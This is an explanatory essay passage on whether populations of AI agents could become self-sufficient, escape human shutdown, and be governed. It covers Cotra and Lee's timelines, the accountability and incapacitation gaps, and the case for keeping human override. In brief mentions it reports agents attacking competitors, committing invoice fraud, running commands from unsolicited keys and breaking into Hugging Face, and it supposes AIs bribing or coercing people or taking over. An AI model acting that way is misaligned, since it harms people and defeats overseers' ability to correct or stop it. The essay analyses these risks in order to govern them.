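The group may not agree to act, however. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) discusses Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that obscures who has sent money to whom. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the program kept running. Ethereum's users could have removed it with another fork, but they did not. Sanctions did greatly reduce its use, because companies complied with them.

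An agent population would probably be easier to stop this way. Tornado Cash could lose most of its users and still work for the rest, but if the ten agents lost most of their customers, they would run out of money within days.

### Doing without people altogether

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, has described a condition under which AIs would no longer need people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it and its machines could go on making more copies of the AIs indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died.

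To avoid shutting down, such a population would have to keep repairing its power supply, its buildings and the chips it runs on. To grow, Cotra explains, it would also need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. AIs that had the skills to run a power station but still relied on people for the physical work would not yet be self-sufficient, because they might not be able to build robots fast enough to take over that work.

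A population of AI models that buys compute still depends on others for electricity and hardware upkeep. With automated industry, it would provide both itself. The models would direct robots to repair the servers and power stations that keep the models running. The population would then make the structures that channel its energy, much as a cell makes its membrane and enzymes. It would still need ore and either sunlight or fuel, but it would not need customers, because it would have no one to pay.

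Independence can also come in degrees. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks how much an industry's output would fall if all its workers left. Farming output would fall by 100%, because tractors can't farm without people. She calls an industry's machines "adequate" once they could produce anything at all without people. They reach "parity" when losing them would reduce output more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

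AIs that could adequately do all the work of producing and running AI would have roughly reached bare self-sufficiency. They could survive without people but might lose nearly all their output if people left, so they would still have a strong reason to keep them.

### When might it happen?

In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee trace this gap to several disagreements about physical work.

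Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is that their AI isn't good enough, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies more valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are also a serious obstacle. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, whereas robots have difficulty picking things up without crushing them.

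Lee also expects progress to be slow because robots need repair. A robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor will not pay for itself, while a human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still far from common.

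The forecasts also depend on how many robots are enough. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, while Cotra talks about millions. If manufacturers made 10,000 capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, but would need more than three further years to reach 100 million. Steady doubling would therefore fit Cotra's date only if millions of robots are enough and the doubling starts almost at once.

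Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, meaning workers' know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories cannot keep up with demand. She also expects future AI systems to be good at working things out by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating the remaining jobs would make a factory much more productive, because he assumes machines already do most of the routine work.

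Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She thinks the number could fall to thousands well before it reaches zero, with AI directing the remaining workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before full automation, but he thinks it would take far more people because the last 1% of the work is spread around the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile.

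A smaller workforce would not necessarily have less power. By Emerson's reasoning, a thousand irreplaceable people would have great power over the AIs, and they could organise a strike more easily than ten million could. But the AIs could bribe or coerce a thousand people more easily, which is why Cotra wants researchers to track how many such people there are.

Lee's examples are good evidence that physical technology spreads slowly when people do the engineering, but weaker evidence about how fast it would spread if AI did much of it. Cotra's date depends on robots, factories and mines all progressing at the same time, and a delay in any of them could hold up the rest. She also allows that very capable AI could bypass humanoid robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines, though Lee suspects this would take decades.

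An earlier estimate was closer to Lee's. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, listed 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself and concluded that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century without substantial human help. But language models of the time rated the difficulty of these technologies, so the ratings are weak evidence about engineering in the 2030s.

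### Is self-sufficiency a fair test of autonomy?

By a comparable test, hardly any organism would be autonomous, because almost no species could survive without all the others. People would starve, and most plants would eventually run short of nutrients that microbes recycle. The closest to an exception may be *Desulforudis audaxviator*, a bacterium that biologists found living almost alone in water deep in a South African gold mine. It can make what it needs from simple chemicals there, using energy that ultimately comes from radioactive rock.

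Cotra's test also requires growth, which self-maintenance does not. A group of AIs that repaired its machines for centuries without adding to them would fail the test but meet the enactivist requirement very well. Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a clear milestone for forecasting whether AI could take over the world, not as a test of autonomy.

A critic could reply that an AI population with its own mines and factories is more like an ecosystem than a species. Ecosystems recycle most of what they need, so requiring self-sufficiency may be less unfair than it looks. But the original claim was about a group of agents, not the whole system that supports them, and people consider a wolf autonomous even though only its forest is self-sufficient.

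A more reasonable test would be whether the population makes and repairs enough of its own working parts, as a silkworm does even though its keeper feeds it. Agents that bought their chips but ran and repaired their own servers might pass, while the ten agents would still fail.

Self-sufficiency would not guarantee self-government either. Suppose a government built a fully automated chain of mines, chip factories and power stations, run by AIs that obeyed its every order. The AIs could survive if every human died, but until then the government would control them.

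### The case for keeping the dependence

Some researchers think AI populations should keep depending on people. Masumori and colleagues suggest that alignment (the problem of making AI behave acceptably) should be understood as compatibility between what different parties need to persist, rather than as obedience. The OpenLife agents rely on budgets, platforms, human oversight and recognition from other agents. Masumori and colleagues think these ties might make autonomous agents easier to live with, because an agent that needs others has a reason not to drive them away.

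The researchers running the experiment have so far not seen the agents try to seize resources, escape containment or escalate conflicts on their own. They caution that this doesn't guarantee safety, because they supervise the experiment closely. The experiment also couldn't show what a larger and richer population of agents would do.

Dependence can also cause harm. Masumori and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes attacked competitors instead of carrying out their tasks. In OpenLife, the agent liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. Hyperdimensional predicts that some self-funding agents will turn to crime because it can pay better than odd jobs. Whether needing money makes agents behave well depends on how they can get it. The false invoices in Bottleneck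 Labs' trial suggest that some will try fraud.

Cotra's definition suggests that AIs that want to persist have a reason to keep people alive while they still depend on them. If they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would soon stop running. This dependence protects people against extinction more than against domination. Cotra thinks AIs might control the world while still relying on humans for physical work.

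Yamakawa notes that people might deliberately delay the AIs' self-sufficiency to keep their own bargaining power, and warns that this could entrench a conflict with AIs that are meant to preserve themselves. This fits Emerson's theory that unequal relationships are unstable because they tempt the stronger party to use its power. If he is right, dependence is more likely to keep the peace when people also need the AIs.

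The strongest practical argument for keeping override power concerns who is responsible when an agent does harm. Nobody can sue the agent itself, and Hu and Rong point out that everyone in a layered system can reasonably pass responsibility upwards. A cable company does not choose what people send over its cables, and the owner of a sealed processor cannot see what it is running.

Hu and Rong's later paper on decentralised AI distinguishes two problems. There is an accountability gap when nobody can identify a person or company to hold responsible, and an "incapacitation gap" when the authorities can identify someone but that person cannot stop the system. Tornado Cash has the second problem, because a court could imprison its co-founder but he could not switch it off. Making a company legally liable for an agent would close the accountability gap, but it would not help the victims of an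 agent that was still running.

Buterin's objection to self-funding agents is about correction more than punishment. ForkLog quotes him as warning against "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, which he thinks leads agents to produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems. Customers do give a self-funding agent feedback every day, as a defender could point out, but only on what they buy. The people it spams or defrauds can't correct it by refusing to buy.

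### Why some people want independent agents

Artificial-life researchers have a scientific interest in self-maintaining systems. Masumori and colleagues want to find out what a system needs to maintain itself, and they think the best way is to build one and see where it fails. Yamakawa also describes practical uses. A spacecraft far from Earth, for example, would benefit from self-repair, and some people hope that AI will eventually explore space as humanity's successor.

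Supporters of decentralised systems have a more political reason. They want programs that no company or government can censor, and they would rather trust public rules than an administrator. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone shows why this might appeal to people with no interest in artificial life. Their businesses could lose a tool they rely on because of a decision they had no part in.

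Hyperdimensional defends coexistence with independent agents but does not welcome their arrival. It expects them to appear whatever the law says, and describes meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release them. Some of these people see the release as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can never be unsafe. The essay argues that a complete ban would shut law-abiding agents out of legitimate work and push them towards crime. It proposes giving every agent a lasting identifier so that businesses could refuse to deal with criminal agents and trade with the rest. Lawful agents might then provide cheap services to stay in existence, somewhat as plants produce oxygen.

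The argument about bans is plausible for agents that nobody can stop, but it is a poor reason to create more of them. Most of the other benefits do not require immunity from shutdown. OpenLife does its research with a switch that humans control, a spacecraft can repair itself and still stop when ordered, and an agent can sell cheap services while a responsible owner controls it.

Protection from censorship is different, because it requires that some people can't stop the agent. But it might be enough that no single party can stop it alone. Hu and Rong ask whether engineers could build infrastructure that resists arbitrary interference but still responds to legitimate decisions. For instance, a host might be able to stop the ten agents only with a court's approval.

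Such a safeguard would have to work quickly. The Ethereum fork took almost five weeks, and it succeeded only because the fund's rules happened to keep the stolen money from being moved. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage in much less time.
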